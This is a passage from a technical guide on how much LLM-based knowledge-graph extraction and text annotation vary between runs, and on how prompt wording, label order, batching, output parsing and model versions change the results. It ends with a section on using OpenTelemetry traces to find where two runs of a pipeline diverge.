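The most thorough repeat test of extraction, by Giordano and Razniewski, extracted facts that a model had learned in training, rather than facts from documents. Their program crawls the model. It starts with one entity, such as Hammurabi, and prompts the model for every fact it can give about him, as triples. The model then classifies each object in those triples as a named entity or not, and the program prompts it about each new entity in turn. The crawl ends when no new entities turn up.

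An earlier crawl of GPT-4o-mini, with no limit on the topic, had produced 101 million triples and cost $3,500, and it ended only because its researchers capped it. Giordano and Razniewski made repetition affordable by restricting each crawl to one topic. They ran GPT-4.1-mini ten times on each of three topics, at temperature zero and with nothing changed between runs:

| Topic | Entities per run | Coefficient of variation | Jaccard overlap | Close matches |
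|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ancient Babylon | 1,670 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 58.3% |
| *The Big Bang Theory*, a television comedy | 163 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 61.3% |
| DAX 40, the German share index | 274 | 0.13 | 0.51 | 69.0% |

The graph's size was fairly stable between runs, but its contents were not. Giordano and Razniewski report that about a third of the elements matched exactly for Babylon. Since the runs were of similar size, this means that two runs shared about half their entities. The 58.3 per cent of entities with a close match includes these exact matches, so allowing for rewording adds only about 9 percentage points. About two fifths of the entities in one run had no close counterpart in another.

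The first two Babylon runs show the same thing directly. The first run contained 1,060 entities with no exact match in the second, and only 152 of them, or 14 per cent, had a close match. Giordano and Razniewski also picked 20 of the entities missing from the second run and traced why each was missing:

- **No path to the entity (10):** The crawl never reached an entity that would have led to it. The second run missed Tushratta, for example, because none of the three entities that mention him came up.
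- **Different name (5):** "Shutruk-Nahhunte" became "King Shutruk-Nakhkhunte".
- **Missing relation (3):** The second run did reach an entity that could have led to the missing one, but the model left out the connecting fact.
- **Different type (2):** The first run treated "god of wisdom" as a named entity and the second as plain text, which the crawl doesn't follow up.

The sample is small, but it suggests that renaming is more common than the 14 per cent figure, perhaps because a threshold of 0.95 misses looser rewordings such as "exile of Israelites" and "Exile of Jewish population". Even so, three quarters of the sampled differences were not renamings.

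Whole facts overlap less than entities because all three parts of a triple have to match. An average Babylon run produced 11,671 triples. Giordano and Razniewski list how many triples appeared in at least two runs, at least three, and so on. These counts imply that two runs shared about 4,200 triples on average, or 36 per cent of a run, which is a Jaccard overlap of about 0.22. Some of the unshared triples must state the same facts in different words.

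The runs differed from the first request. Each began by asking about Hammurabi with the same prompt at temperature zero, yet the number of triples about him ranged from 14 to 40. All 14 triples in the shortest list also appeared in the longest, so part of the variation comes from how soon the model stops listing facts. Other lists had little in common. One run returned 33 triples and another 17, and only 3 were the same. For the Celestial Bull, an entity further from the start, two runs produced the same seven triples and the other eight produced none.

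Well-known entities were more stable. Giordano and Razniewski measured popularity by the number of statements about an entity in Wikidata, a free public database of facts. Among the Babylon entities missing from Wikidata, the Jaccard overlap was 0.22 and 48.7 per cent had close matches. For the most popular quarter, the figures were 0.51 and 72.3 per cent. The obscure entities may include some that the model made up as well as real but little-known ones. The researchers did not check whether the facts were true, so they can't say how many of the unstable ones were false.

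### What changed the crawl and what did not

Raising the temperature to 1 made almost no difference to the Babylon crawl, although it clearly affects labels. The Jaccard overlap was 0.32 and the share of close matches was 57.2 per cent, both barely below the figures at temperature zero. One likely reason is that the runs at temperature zero had already diverged so much. Small differences between them could grow because each answer was a long list that determined the next questions.

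The starting entity made no difference either. Giordano and Razniewski ran ten more crawls from ten different entities, including an obscure goddess and the Akkadian language, and the results overlapped as much as those of ten crawls that all started from Hammurabi.

Changing the language of the prompt had a far larger effect. The number of entities ranged from 412 in Turkish to 11,759 in Italian, and only 28 per cent of entities had a close match after machine translation into English, though the translation caused part of this mismatch. The Italian, German and French crawls were still running after 96 hours, mainly because the model kept producing slightly longer versions of entities it had already named, such as "government of Elam" and then "government of Elam during the Babylonian period". A crawl may never finish if it counts each new wording as a new entity.

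The choice of model mattered too. Three of the six models tested did not finish within 96 hours, and Llama 4 Scout had produced about 440,000 entities by then, many of them invented or off topic. The three models that finished had a Jaccard overlap of 0.27, and 49.7 per cent of entities had close matches.

### Keeping only what several runs find

Combining runs made the Babylon results more stable. Giordano and Razniewski divided nine of the ten runs into three groups of three and kept only the entities that appeared in every run of a group. The share of close matches between the three sets was 75 per cent, up from 58.3 per cent between single runs. But each set contained only 564 to 689 entities, compared with about 1,670 in a single run, and cost three times as much to produce.

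For the graphs they published, they used a looser rule and kept every triple that appeared in at least three of the ten runs. The effect of the cut-off on the Babylon graph is large:

| Triples that appear in at least | Number kept |
|---|---|
| 1 run | 53,320 |
| 2 runs | 20,859 |
| 3 runs | 12,738 |
| 5 runs | 6,532 |
| 10 runs | 1,160 |

They chose three because the curve bends most sharply there, and it also gives a graph about as large as one from a single run. They did not test how much this version would change if they repeated all ten runs. Voting also favours facts that a model produces most readily, which tend to concern popular entities. A project that needs obscure facts would lose many of them, and voting would not remove a false fact that the model repeats in every run.

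### Does a source document make extraction steadier?

Extraction from news reports was about as unstable as the triples on Babylon, even though giving every run the same text should narrow what it can extract. *ATOM* (Lairgi, Moncla and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4.1 to extract facts from the opening paragraphs of *New York Times* articles about COVID-19. Each fact consisted of a subject, a relation, an object, and the times at which the fact began and stopped being true. Two repeat runs at temperature zero had Jaccard overlaps of 0.21 and 0.22 with the first run.

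Requiring all five parts of a fact to match is a demanding test. If each part independently matched 90 per cent of the time, all five would match for only 59 per cent of facts. A low overlap can therefore reflect small differences in wording or dates as well as missing facts, and the overlap alone doesn't distinguish between them.

ATOM, the system Lairgi and colleagues built, first uses a model to split the text into atomic facts, which are short sentences that each make sense alone and contain one piece of information. From the pump 4 report, the model might write "The controller froze", "The night operator restarted pump 4 after the controller froze" and "The lower bay flooded". A model then extracts the structured facts from these sentences instead of the original paragraph.

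| | From paragraphs | From atomic facts |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with first run, second run | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Overlap with first run, third run | 0.22 | 0.53 |
| Share of the reference facts found, ignoring dates | 40.5% | 72.0% |
| Share of extracted facts that were correct, ignoring dates | 66.7% | 57.2% |

An overlap of about 0.55 means that two runs share roughly 70 per cent of their facts, compared with about 35 per cent without the split. The extraction also became much more complete, probably because a model that reads a full paragraph extracts mainly the most prominent facts. Precision fell, however, because the model sometimes added plausible details that were not in the reference data when it spelled out each sentence.

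The gain in stability may be smaller for the whole system. Lairgi and colleagues describe repeating only the extraction, on the same atomic facts. In normal use, a model would also split the text into atomic facts again, and any change in those facts would carry over into the extraction.

Fixing the form of the facts in advance seems to help more. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) extracted claims from the reasoning that models wrote while solving logic puzzles. Each claim had to follow one of a few set forms, such as which number belongs in which cell, and ordinary code extracted some of the claims without a model. They ran the extraction with GPT-5.2 three times on the same piece of reasoning, and the average Jaccard overlap was 0.79 for a text by DeepSeek V3.2, 0.89 for one by Kimi K2 and 0.98 for one by Qwen3. The lists were short, averaging 23 to 38 distinct claims, and puzzles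 leave far less room for interpretation than news, so the set forms can't explain all of the agreement.

The overlap also depended as much on the text as on the extractor. When Berdoz and colleagues repeated the test with five other extractors, the overlap ranged from 0.65 to 0.98, and no extractor was the most consistent on all three texts. A project therefore needs to test its own extractor on its own documents.

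Higher overlap did not always make the final statistics more stable. Berdoz and colleagues used each graph to calculate a score for how efficiently the model had reasoned, and the three texts scored between 0.82 and 0.95. Across the repeated extractions, the standard deviation of this score was 0.059 for the Kimi text, which had an overlap of 0.89, but only 0.022 for the DeepSeek text, which had an overlap of 0.79. This is only an illustration, since there was one text per model, but it shows why someone who wants a summary statistic should directly measure how much that statistic varies.

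Extraction from industrial technical documents also varies between runs. In *From Document Silos to Process Intelligence*, Amirmoshiri, Sahneh and Jangjou (2026) built a knowledge graph from reports on drug manufacturing at the pharmaceutical company Sanofi. Two runs on one document found 94 and 91 entities at a temperature of 0.2, and two more found 83 and 86 at zero. The entities' descriptions and their links to source passages also changed. The researchers note that two runs per setting are too few to separate an effect of temperature from ordinary variation. They report the number of entities but not the overlap between runs, so the runs that found 83 and 86 could have shared all 83 or far fewer.

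Their extraction program processes a document in sections and calls the model several times. They suspect that an early difference between runs can change how the program later merges near-duplicates, but they did not test this.

### When the model also invents the categories

The widest choice arises when a model has to design the categories before anyone can use them. Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?*, tested this on records from software projects. A taxonomy is a system of categories, often with several levels. They compared two methods:

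- **TnT-LLM** has a model summarise every text, then draft a set of categories and revise it as it reads further batches.
- **CLIMB** first groups the texts by the similarity of their embeddings, and then has a model name the groups and arrange them into a hierarchy.

Nakashima and colleagues ran each method five times with each of five models to generate taxonomies. They estimated that repeating their full study five times would cost about $2,300, so they used only their cheapest data set, which has 81 texts and six human-made categories on a single level. The prompt also specified how many categories to produce.

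Even with that instruction, the number of categories varied by one or two between runs of TnT-LLM, depending on the model. With CLIMB it stayed the same for four of the five models, partly because the researchers set the number of groups before the model named them. They also scored how closely each taxonomy matched the human one in structure and meaning. TnT-LLM's score differed by 5 to 22 points between its best and worst runs, against an average of 52 on this data set, and CLIMB's differed by 2 to 10 points.

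CLIMB's advantage was less consistent for the categories themselves. The share of human categories that it roughly recovered varied less than TnT-LLM's for three models and more for the other two. Although CLIMB was the steadier method, its categories overlapped in meaning more often than TnT-LLM's across all eight of the study's data sets, and its quality scores averaged about one point lower on a five-point scale.

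These ranges probably understate the variation between runs. Nakashima and colleagues compared each run with the human taxonomy rather than with the other runs, and two quite different taxonomies can resemble the human one equally well. A larger taxonomy with several levels would also leave more room for differences. If two runs produced different sets of categories for the water company, it could not compare the totals until someone had matched the categories.

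### Which differences can a user repair?

When two runs give the same entity different names, the difference is the easiest kind to repair, because a merging step can join the two versions. For example, Sanofi's chemists write acetonitrile as "MeCN", "ACN" or "CH3CN". Amirmoshiri and colleagues merged 3,236 mentions into 537 entities, and 89 per cent of the merges relied on exact names, recorded aliases or a curated list of synonyms. The merging step uses no language model, so the same extracted mentions always produce the same entities.

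Merging by similarity is riskier. Amirmoshiri and colleagues used embeddings for only 2 per cent of their merges, with a high threshold and rules that block chemically impossible merges. Lairgi and colleagues warn that their similarity threshold can merge different things with similar names, such as the models GPT-5 and GPT-3.5. The water company would have the same problem with "pump 4" and "pump 5". A wrong merge makes two runs look more alike while making both less accurate. The company can undo the merge if it has kept the original mentions.

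A missing fact is a bigger problem because merging cannot restore it. Pooling several runs recovers every fact that at least one run found, but it also keeps every error. The ten Babylon runs together produced more than four times as many triples as a single run, and 61 per cent of those triples appeared in only one run. The counts alone do not distinguish correct facts that few runs found from inventions or rewordings.

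Missing facts matter less to someone who needs only a study's overall result. In *A Framework for Assessing LLM Consistency in Knowledge Engineering*, Saeedizade, Alharbi and colleagues propose three tests for research that uses language models to build knowledge graphs and the vocabularies behind them. The first test repeats the study unchanged and is the only one that measures variation between runs. The second uses an updated version of the model, and the third a different model. They applied the tests to 59 experiments from five published studies and found behaviour consistent with the original results in 81.4 per cent of cases, although individual outputs varied.

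That percentage combines all three tests, so it doesn't show how often plain repetition succeeded. Each repeatability test used three runs, according to the journal's published reviews of an earlier draft by Saeedizade and colleagues, and one reviewer found the criteria for passing unclear. Even when the overall score is consistent, a safety officer who searches the graph for incidents involving one pump can miss an incident because a single triple is missing.

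Facts extracted from documents can be checked against the source text. Amirmoshiri and colleagues link most of their entities to the passages that mention them, and conclude that regulated uses need either a model service that accepts a seed or an extraction step that checks its results against the source text. Earlier tests of hosted services showed that a seed alone may not be enough. Checking against the text can also find facts that every run missed. For a crawl of a model's own knowledge, this is possible only if there is an outside source to compare it with.

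## How much do wording, batching and model version change the labels?

Two runs made weeks apart rarely have the same configuration. In the meantime, someone at the water company may clarify a category, start sending 20 reports per request to save money, or replace a model that the provider has withdrawn. Such changes often affect the results more than repeating the run unchanged does. Reiss found this for wording, and Messing's variance components showed it for the choice of model.

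### From 12 to 85 percentage points

Camuffo and colleagues trace unstable annotation to five sources: how the researcher defines the concept, how the prompt presents the task, the particular model's tendencies, how a parser extracts the label, and how the wider system (model versions, hardware, rules for combining outputs) produces the final value.

To measure some of these effects, they asked a model to choose between the same two business plans, changing one part of the prompt at a time. They collected 20 answers for each version of the prompt at temperature 1 and compared the probabilities of choosing plan A.

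| Change to the prompt | Shift in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Synonyms | 3 (not significant) |
| "More likely to succeed" becomes "better written" | 13 |
| A famous backer replaces an unknown one | 13 |
| Founder's view replaces investor's view | 16 |
| Clauses restructured, compared with other phrasings | 8 to 28 |
| Environmental activist's view replaces investor's view | 69 |
| Environmental activist's view replaces founder's view | 85 |

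The paper's summary attributes shifts of 12 to 85 points to "minor design choices". Asking about writing quality instead of likely success, or naming Peter Thiel or Elon Musk as a backer, produced the smallest shifts. Asking the model to answer as an environmental activist instead of as the founder produced the largest. Changing the role or the question is hardly minor, since an activist could reasonably judge the plans differently, and writing quality is not the same as likely success. The restructured clauses are better evidence of instability because they kept the intended meaning.

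All these figures come from one pair of plans, so we can't tell from them how many labels would change in a whole collection. A shift in probability also doesn't always change the label. Over 100 identical requests, GPT-4o's probability of choosing plan A ranged from 0.68 to 0.92. It never fell below 0.5, so greedy decoding would have chosen A every time.

### Unclear category definitions

When a definition doesn't settle a case, the model has to rely on whatever it associates with the category. The water company's "maintenance lapse" might or might not include a repair that a manager postponed, and two slightly different prompts can lead the model to different answers.

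Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc (2024), in *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?*, list four sources of measurement error: unclear guidelines, unreliable human reference labels, the prompt built around the guidelines, and the choice of model. To refine the guidelines, several people label a sample independently, discuss their disagreements, rewrite the guidelines and repeat this until they agree on new texts. Across six tasks, GPT-4o's kappa with expert labels was 0.1 to 0.5 higher with the refined guidelines than with guidelines written in one go. This comparison is biased towards the refined guidelines, because the experts had used them to produce the reference labels.

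Those experts had also learned rules that weren't in the written guidelines. Their average kappa with each other was 0.61 when they classified the intent of messages in customer-service conversations. Three other assistants, who received only the finished guidelines, reached 0.23. The models agreed more with these assistants than with the experts on this task, possibly because neither the models nor the assistants knew the unwritten rules. Krippendorff forbade coders to discuss hard cases because they might develop unwritten rules like these.

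A clearer definition helps only if the model uses it. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* by swapping definitions between categories, so that "rally" might be defined as a march. On 1,000 reports of US protests, across ten rearrangements, Mistral-7B kept the original label 55.8 per cent of the time and followed the written definition 10.8 per cent of the time. On reports of political violence in Pakistan, the figures were 20.9 and 12.9 per cent, and most answers matched neither.

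Extra training on human-labelled examples made the models reproduce the original labels more often, but it didn't reliably make them follow the definitions. The conflict is artificial and the models are small, so current large models may do better. Still, the result suggests that renaming a category could sometimes change more labels than rewriting its definition.

### Prompt wording

Prompt stability scoring, which Barrie and colleagues introduced in 2024, measures how much the labels depend on the wording of a prompt:

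1. The researcher writes the task description and a separate instruction on the output format. The format instruction never changes.
2. PEGASUS, a paraphrasing model, rewrites the description. Barrie and colleagues generated ten versions at each of 25 temperatures, from 0.1 to 5. A higher temperature gives looser paraphrases and eventually garbled ones.
3. The annotating model labels the same texts with every version. Barrie and colleagues used up to 500 texts and ran each version three times.
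4. The researcher calculates Krippendorff's alpha across the versions at each paraphrasing temperature.

Thirty runs of the original prompt give a separate score for comparison. With GPT-3.5, this same-prompt score was above 0.8 for most of the 12 tasks. But on some tasks, the score across paraphrases fell quickly even at low temperatures, when the paraphrases still mostly made sense. Barrie and colleagues recommend reading any paraphrase that scores below 0.8. A low score is expected if the paraphrase is garbled, but if its meaning is intact, the labels depend on incidental wording.

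In a retest of the four least stable tasks, GPT-4o-mini's labels were generally more stable. The exception was guessing how people voted from profiles that left out their party and ideology, since a better model can't supply information missing from the text. The full study produced 3.1 million labels for about $158. A 2 per cent sample, which cost about $3, showed the same basic trends for most tasks.

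An automatic paraphrase can change the meaning slightly, and the score then reflects the change in meaning as well as the change in wording. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) examines safety judges, which are models that read a record of what an AI agent did and label it safe or unsafe under a written policy. The policy serves as the codebook. Weng and colleagues rewrote it by changing the sentence structure, substituting synonyms or moving the exceptions to the front. To check that the meaning had not changed, they required three people to agree that each rewrite preserved the policy's force, scope, exceptions and three other properties.

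The judges ran at temperature zero. The last two columns give the share of verdicts that changed after a rewrite, minus the share that differed between identical runs.

| Judge | Identical runs differ | Extra changes, exceptions moved | Extra changes, all three rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 2.7% | 1.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 6.4% | 3.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
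| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 6.6% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | −0.8% |

The paper's headline figure of "up to 9.1%" is DeepSeek's result when the exceptions were moved to the front. Gemini's result for changed sentence structure was higher, at 10.4%. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest judge, showed no extra changes.

The baseline should be subtracted because some verdicts change between runs even when the wording stays the same. Suppose a judge labels a record unsafe with probability $p$ under the original policy and $q$ under the rewrite. Two runs of the original differ with probability $2p(1-p)$. A run of the original differs from a run of the rewrite with probability $p(1-q) + q(1-p)$. If the rewrite has no effect, $q$ equals $p$ and the difference between these two probabilities is zero. Without the subtraction, GPT-5.4-mini would look like the least stable of the four smaller judges. Roughly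 7 to 9 per cent of its verdicts changed after each rewrite, but 6.8 per cent would have changed anyway.

The subtraction can still miss real effects on boundary texts. If $p$ is 0.5, a run of the original differs from a run of the rewrite half the time whatever $q$ is, so the subtraction gives zero even if the rewrite makes the judge certain. Rerunning the rewrite as well solves this because it gives a second baseline. Subtracting the average of the two baselines leaves $(p-q)^2$, which is zero only if the wording has no effect on that text.

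Weng and colleagues also replaced a strict policy with a lenient one. This changed 32 to 71 per cent of verdicts, almost all from unsafe to safe, so the judges respond to the content of the policy. In the paper's figures, a real change has several times the effect of a cosmetic one, although the paper describes the responses to the two as comparable in strength.

Results for one prompt may not hold for another. GPT-5.4-mini had the fewest extra changes of the four smaller judges under this policy and the most under a second policy. A team therefore has to test its own instructions.

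### Order of labels

The order in which a prompt lists the categories can affect the label, although it should not. Language models read from left to right. Li (2025) explains in *Old Experience Helps* that a model therefore processes the first option without the others as context, and the last option with all the earlier ones as context. Models can also favour particular letters or positions, regardless of which categories they stand for.

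Li asked three sizes of Llama 3.1 whether the main contribution of each of 816 biomedical papers was a hypothesis, a technical advance or a new finding. Li then reordered the options, or asked what the main contribution was *not*. Depending on the prompt, 10.5 to 25.4 per cent of the smallest model's labels changed. The average for the largest model was just above 5 per cent. Labels for papers in the rarest category, hypotheses, generally changed most often. These figures include any labels that would have changed if Li had simply run the original prompt again.

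Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, had ten recent models rate the sentiment of 200 film reviews from 1 to 5, with 25 labelled examples in the prompt. In one version of the prompt 1 meant "very negative", and in the other it meant "very positive". After they converted the numbers back to their meanings, 8.5 to 19.5 per cent of labels differed between the two versions at temperature zero. They attribute all of these differences to the reversal, but they used hosted models, whose labels can vary between runs even at temperature zero.

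The second test, run at a temperature of 0.7, compares reversing the scale with repeating the same prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed no labels between identical runs and 10.5 per cent of labels when the scale was reversed. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the figures were 16 and 21 per cent. Reversing the scale changed significantly more labels than repeating the prompt for six of the ten models. For the other four, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

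The position of the examples could matter more than the order of the labels. When the examples were placed before the review, after it, or split around it, 61.5 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4.5's labels changed at least once. The lowest share for any model was 13.5 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell by 26 percentage points when the examples came after the review.

Order effects can also be close to zero. In *Maya a1* (2026), Gemma 4 31B labelled three small data sets with every rotation of the option list, and between 0 and 2.4 per cent of labels changed. The model's average accuracy was at least 96.6 per cent on each set, so probably few of the texts were borderline.

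### Several texts in one prompt

Putting several texts into one prompt saves money because the model processes the instructions once per batch instead of once per text. The user chooses this kind of batching, which is separate from the way a server groups requests. Batching texts in a prompt can change their labels because each text becomes part of the context for the others. For example, the model might give a report of a small leak a higher severity score after nine routine reports than after nine reports of floods.

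The best evidence that batching does little harm comes from *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs* (Pipal, Vogel and colleagues, 2026). Eight models labelled 3,962 tweets from Gilardi and colleagues' study on four questions, in batches of 1 to 1,000. For six of them, accuracy with 100 tweets per prompt was within 2 percentage points of accuracy with one, while token costs fell by more than 80 per cent. The exceptions were GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, whose accuracy fell by 27 to 36 points in batches of 250 or more, partly because many of their outputs were unreadable.

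Two sets of labels can be equally accurate and still differ on many tweets. If a model is right on 80 per cent of tweets both singly and in batches, but its errors fall on entirely different tweets, the two sets of labels will differ on 40 per cent of them. The true figure is probably much lower because the same tweets tend to be hard in both conditions, but Pipal and colleagues report only accuracy. They also ran each condition once, with the tweets in one fixed order, so the study can't show how many labels would change if someone reshuffled the batches.

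When Pipal and colleagues had models sort tweets into six topics, several models became more accurate as the batches grew. The researchers suggest that the other tweets in a batch helped the models identify the boundaries between categories. If so, a tweet's label depends partly on which tweets share its prompt.

Asking many questions about a text in one prompt can also lower accuracy. With ten questions per prompt, every model except GPT-5-nano stayed within 2.2 points of its single-question accuracy. With 25 questions, seven models lost 1.6 to 6.1 points and GPT-5-nano lost 15.5. A four-question prompt padded to the same length with filler text did as well as the ordinary four-question prompt, so the extra questions caused the loss, not the extra length.

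Individual scores can change more than these averages suggest. Camuffo and colleagues had four models score one business venture on ten criteria from 0 to 100, either in ten separate prompts or all in one prompt. GPT-4o's scores for how well the summary was structured shifted by about 15 points between the two methods, while its scores for market strategy barely changed.

### Output format and parsing

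The answer format can change a model's judgement. Camuffo and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini whether plan A was better than plan B. It almost always answered "no" when the choices were yes and no, but leaned towards "yes" when it answered the same question on a five-point scale or a scale from 0 to 100.

In other cases the judgement stays the same but the parser can no longer read it. In *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, Maiti and Chowdhury had eight small open models sort 4,000 news items into four categories and required them to answer in JSON, a text format with named fields that programs can read. They wrote four versions of the prompt with identical requirements and ran each version three times.

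Qwen2.5-7B produced readable JSON in 98.6 per cent of its outputs with the original prompt, but in only about 31 per cent with two of the three paraphrases. Maiti and Chowdhury searched the raw text for the category and found that it usually stayed the same, but a program that discards unreadable outputs would have lost more than two thirds of its labels with either of those paraphrases. Mistral-7B, a model of similar size, produced readable JSON in 96 to 97.5 per cent of its outputs with all four prompts.

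Larger models can have the same problem. In Weng and colleagues' test, Gemini 3 Flash returned malformed JSON for 153 of the rewritten policies. Its rate of extra changes is 7.6 per cent if these cases are excluded and 26.6 per cent if they count as changed verdicts. Both tests asked for JSON in the prompt but did not enforce it. These failures should be much rarer where a service can force the output into a fixed format.

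### Model versions that change or disappear

Different models can apply the same annotation guidelines very differently. Cheng and colleagues gave seven models the same guidelines for nine tasks. When the models judged whether a customer-service conversation had broken down, their kappa with the expert labels ranged from 0.22 for o3-mini to 0.74 for DeepSeek-R1. No model was best on every task. By comparison, moving the guidelines from the user's message to the system prompt, which holds standing instructions, made no significant difference on the one task where they tested this.

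Versions from the same company can also give different answers. For the two business plans, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose plan B in 85 per cent of its answers, while its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, chose plan A in 80 per cent. Changing a setting within one version can also change the results. When Camuffo and colleagues raised GPT-5's reasoning effort from low to high, its average score in another comparison of two ventures rose from 55 to 65 out of 100.

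Projects can't always avoid changing versions, because companies retire old models, and then nobody outside the company can rerun the original configuration. Cheng and colleagues therefore tested whether GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that anyone can download and keep, could replace GPT-4o. They compared how often each model's labels matched the experts' and found no significant difference on any of their six main tasks.

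The paper calls GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-120B statistically equivalent, which is too strong because a test on a few hundred texts can easily miss a real difference. On the customer-service intent task, kappa was 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.19 for GPT-OSS-120B, yet the two still count as equivalent. As with batching, two models can also match the experts equally often while disagreeing with each other on many texts. Before switching models, a project should label the same sample with both and compare the labels text by text, while the old model is still available.

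A silent update, which leaves the model's name unchanged, is harder to notice than a retirement because the user's program keeps working. Cheng and colleagues cite earlier evidence that behaviour can change drastically between adjacent versions, but they did not measure silent updates. They tested dated versions where these existed, such as GPT-4o-2024-08-06. A dated version should stay fixed, although the provider may still change the hardware or software that runs it. With an undated name, labels from March and May could differ because the model changed or because of ordinary run-to-run variation. To find out which, the user needs a fixed set of texts that the model labelled several times in March and can label again in May.

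## How does tracing show where two runs of a pipeline diverge?

When an incident report changes category between two runs, the traces can show which step caused the change if they record enough detail to compare the runs step by step. The right fix depends on the step, because rewriting the category definitions won't help if the extraction step dropped an entity.

### What to record at each step

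| Record for each step | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Exact input, including the completed prompt | Checking whether both runs gave the step the same material |
| Raw output | Seeing changes that the parser hides |
| Parsed output | Seeing what the next step received |
| Prompt and parser versions | Ruling out a change of configuration |
| Model requested, and model named in the response | Noticing when the same name leads to a different version |
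| Settings, such as temperature, seed and length limit | Ruling out a change of configuration, and repeating the step later |
| Every retry | Seeing the outputs that the program rejected |
| Parent step and source of the input | Following a difference back through the pipeline |

A trace should store raw and parsed outputs in separate fields because parsing often goes wrong. In *AgentFixer*, Mulian, Galanti and colleagues (2026) attribute nearly 38 per cent of the task failures they observed in production agent systems to parsing problems, such as malformed JSON and missing fields. If a trace contains only the parsed result, an output cut off at the length limit can look the same as a deliberate decision to leave a report uncoded.

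Retries can hide variation too. Suppose the program asks the model again whenever it can't parse an answer. It might accept the first answer in one run and the third in the next. If the trace keeps only accepted answers, it shows that the label changed but not that formatting failures led to the change.

### Spans and the OpenTelemetry conventions

OpenTelemetry provides a common format for these records. Each span has a name, a start time, an end time, a status that shows whether the operation succeeded, and named fields called attributes. All the spans of one execution share a trace identifier, and every span except the top one also holds its parent's identifier. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An End-to-End Agent Auditing Engine*, use this structure to record AI agents and point out that separate spans let readers compare where runs diverge.

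The water company could create one trace for each report in each run. The top span would cover the whole report, with a child span for each of the four steps. The extraction span would have a child for each passage, and each retry would get its own span. A span's parent is the operation that started it, which isn't always the step that supplied its input. The merging step, for example, reads the extraction step's output, but its parent is the top span. The company should therefore add a field that names the source of each input.

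OpenTelemetry also publishes conventions for naming the attributes of model calls. In April 2026, its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* had fields for the temperature, the seed, the length limit and the reason the model stopped. It also had separate fields for the model requested, such as "gpt-4", and the model that responded, such as "gpt-4-0613". It had no standard field for the prompt version or the parsed label, so users had to add their own.

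The full inputs and outputs are the most useful fields for comparing runs, but they are not recorded by default. OpenTelemetry warns that they are likely to contain sensitive information, including personal data. The water company's reports may name operators and injured people, and the company would also have to protect the copies of those names in a trace store. OpenTelemetry's conventions allow tracing software to filter or shorten the inputs and outputs, but shortening them can remove the part that differs between runs.

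The amount of storage that traces need depends on scale. If each report has five passages, the pipeline makes seven model calls per report: five to extract, one to merge and one to categorise. Ten runs of 1,000 reports make 70,000 calls. At 8 kilobytes per call, their traces take up about 560 megabytes, which is trivial. A company that processed a million reports a day would add 56 gigabytes of traces daily, and would probably keep full texts only for a sample.

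Storing a hash, a short code calculated from a text, takes less space than storing the text itself. Identical texts always have the same hash, and different texts almost never do. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) describes a tracing tool that can optionally hash model inputs. Comparing hashes shows whether two inputs matched but not how they differed, and nobody can rerun a step from a hash. Hashes also don't hide short, predictable texts well, because someone can hash a list of likely names and look for a match.

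The conventions are still unfinished. In May 2026 Greptime (2026), a database company, noted that attribute names could still change and that OpenTelemetry had announced no date for a stable version, though it considered the core concepts settled. OpenTelemetry moved the conventions to a separate repository in June, and Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, found no official release there as of 21 August. Work was still under way in November, when OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) described tests in which AI agents write tracing code that follows the conventions and engineers review it. When comparing traces from different months, recording which version of the conventions each one uses helps avoid errors, since a script may otherwise treat a renamed field as a missing one.

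Even a complete trace can't show what happens inside a hosted model, because the customer sees only the input and the output. A near tie between two tokens, or a change in the server's batch size, appears only as a different output from the same input.

### Finding the first divergence

One trace can't reveal variation, because it records only one of the possible outcomes. The procedure for comparing several is:

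1. Run the pipeline several times on the same report with the same configuration, and save every trace.
2. Align the traces by matching each step in one run with the same step in another. For steps that handle passages, match the passages by their text.
3. Go through the matched steps from the beginning, comparing their inputs and outputs.
4. Note the earliest step whose outputs differ. This is the first divergence.
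5. Do this for every pair of runs, and count how often each step comes first.

If a step received the same input in both runs but produced different outputs, the step itself varies. If the inputs differed, the difference came from earlier in the pipeline, though the step may also vary by itself. If an input differs even though all the earlier outputs match, the trace is missing something, such as a date that the program inserts into the prompt or a list whose order can change.

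Two runs on the water company's report about pump 4 and the frozen controller might produce these traces:

| Step | Run A | Run B | Inputs | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Split | Two passages | Two passages | Same | Same |
| 2. Extract | The controller is equipment | The controller is a person | Same | Different |
| 3. Merge | Controller and night operator stay separate | Controller and night operator become one person | Different | Different |
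| 4. Categorise | Software fault | Operator error | Different | Different |

The two runs first diverge at step 2. Run B's mistake is understandable, because control rooms do employ people called controllers, but it means step 4 gets a list without the machine that froze.

Where two runs first diverge depends on what counts as a difference. If one run lists "pump 4" before "lower bay" and the other reverses them, a character-by-character comparison finds a divergence at step 2, even if the order has no effect. Sorting the lists before comparing them removes such differences. But a later model call receives the list as text, and its output may depend on the order, so both the original and sorted versions are worth comparing. There can also be more than one first divergence. If the extraction step handles five passages separately, the outputs for two of them may differ independently, with neither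 difference explaining the other.

### Repeating one step with its input fixed

The first divergence may not have caused the final difference. Step 4 might have chosen another category even if it had received the same list. The company can test this by holding the earlier outputs fixed and repeating only step 4.

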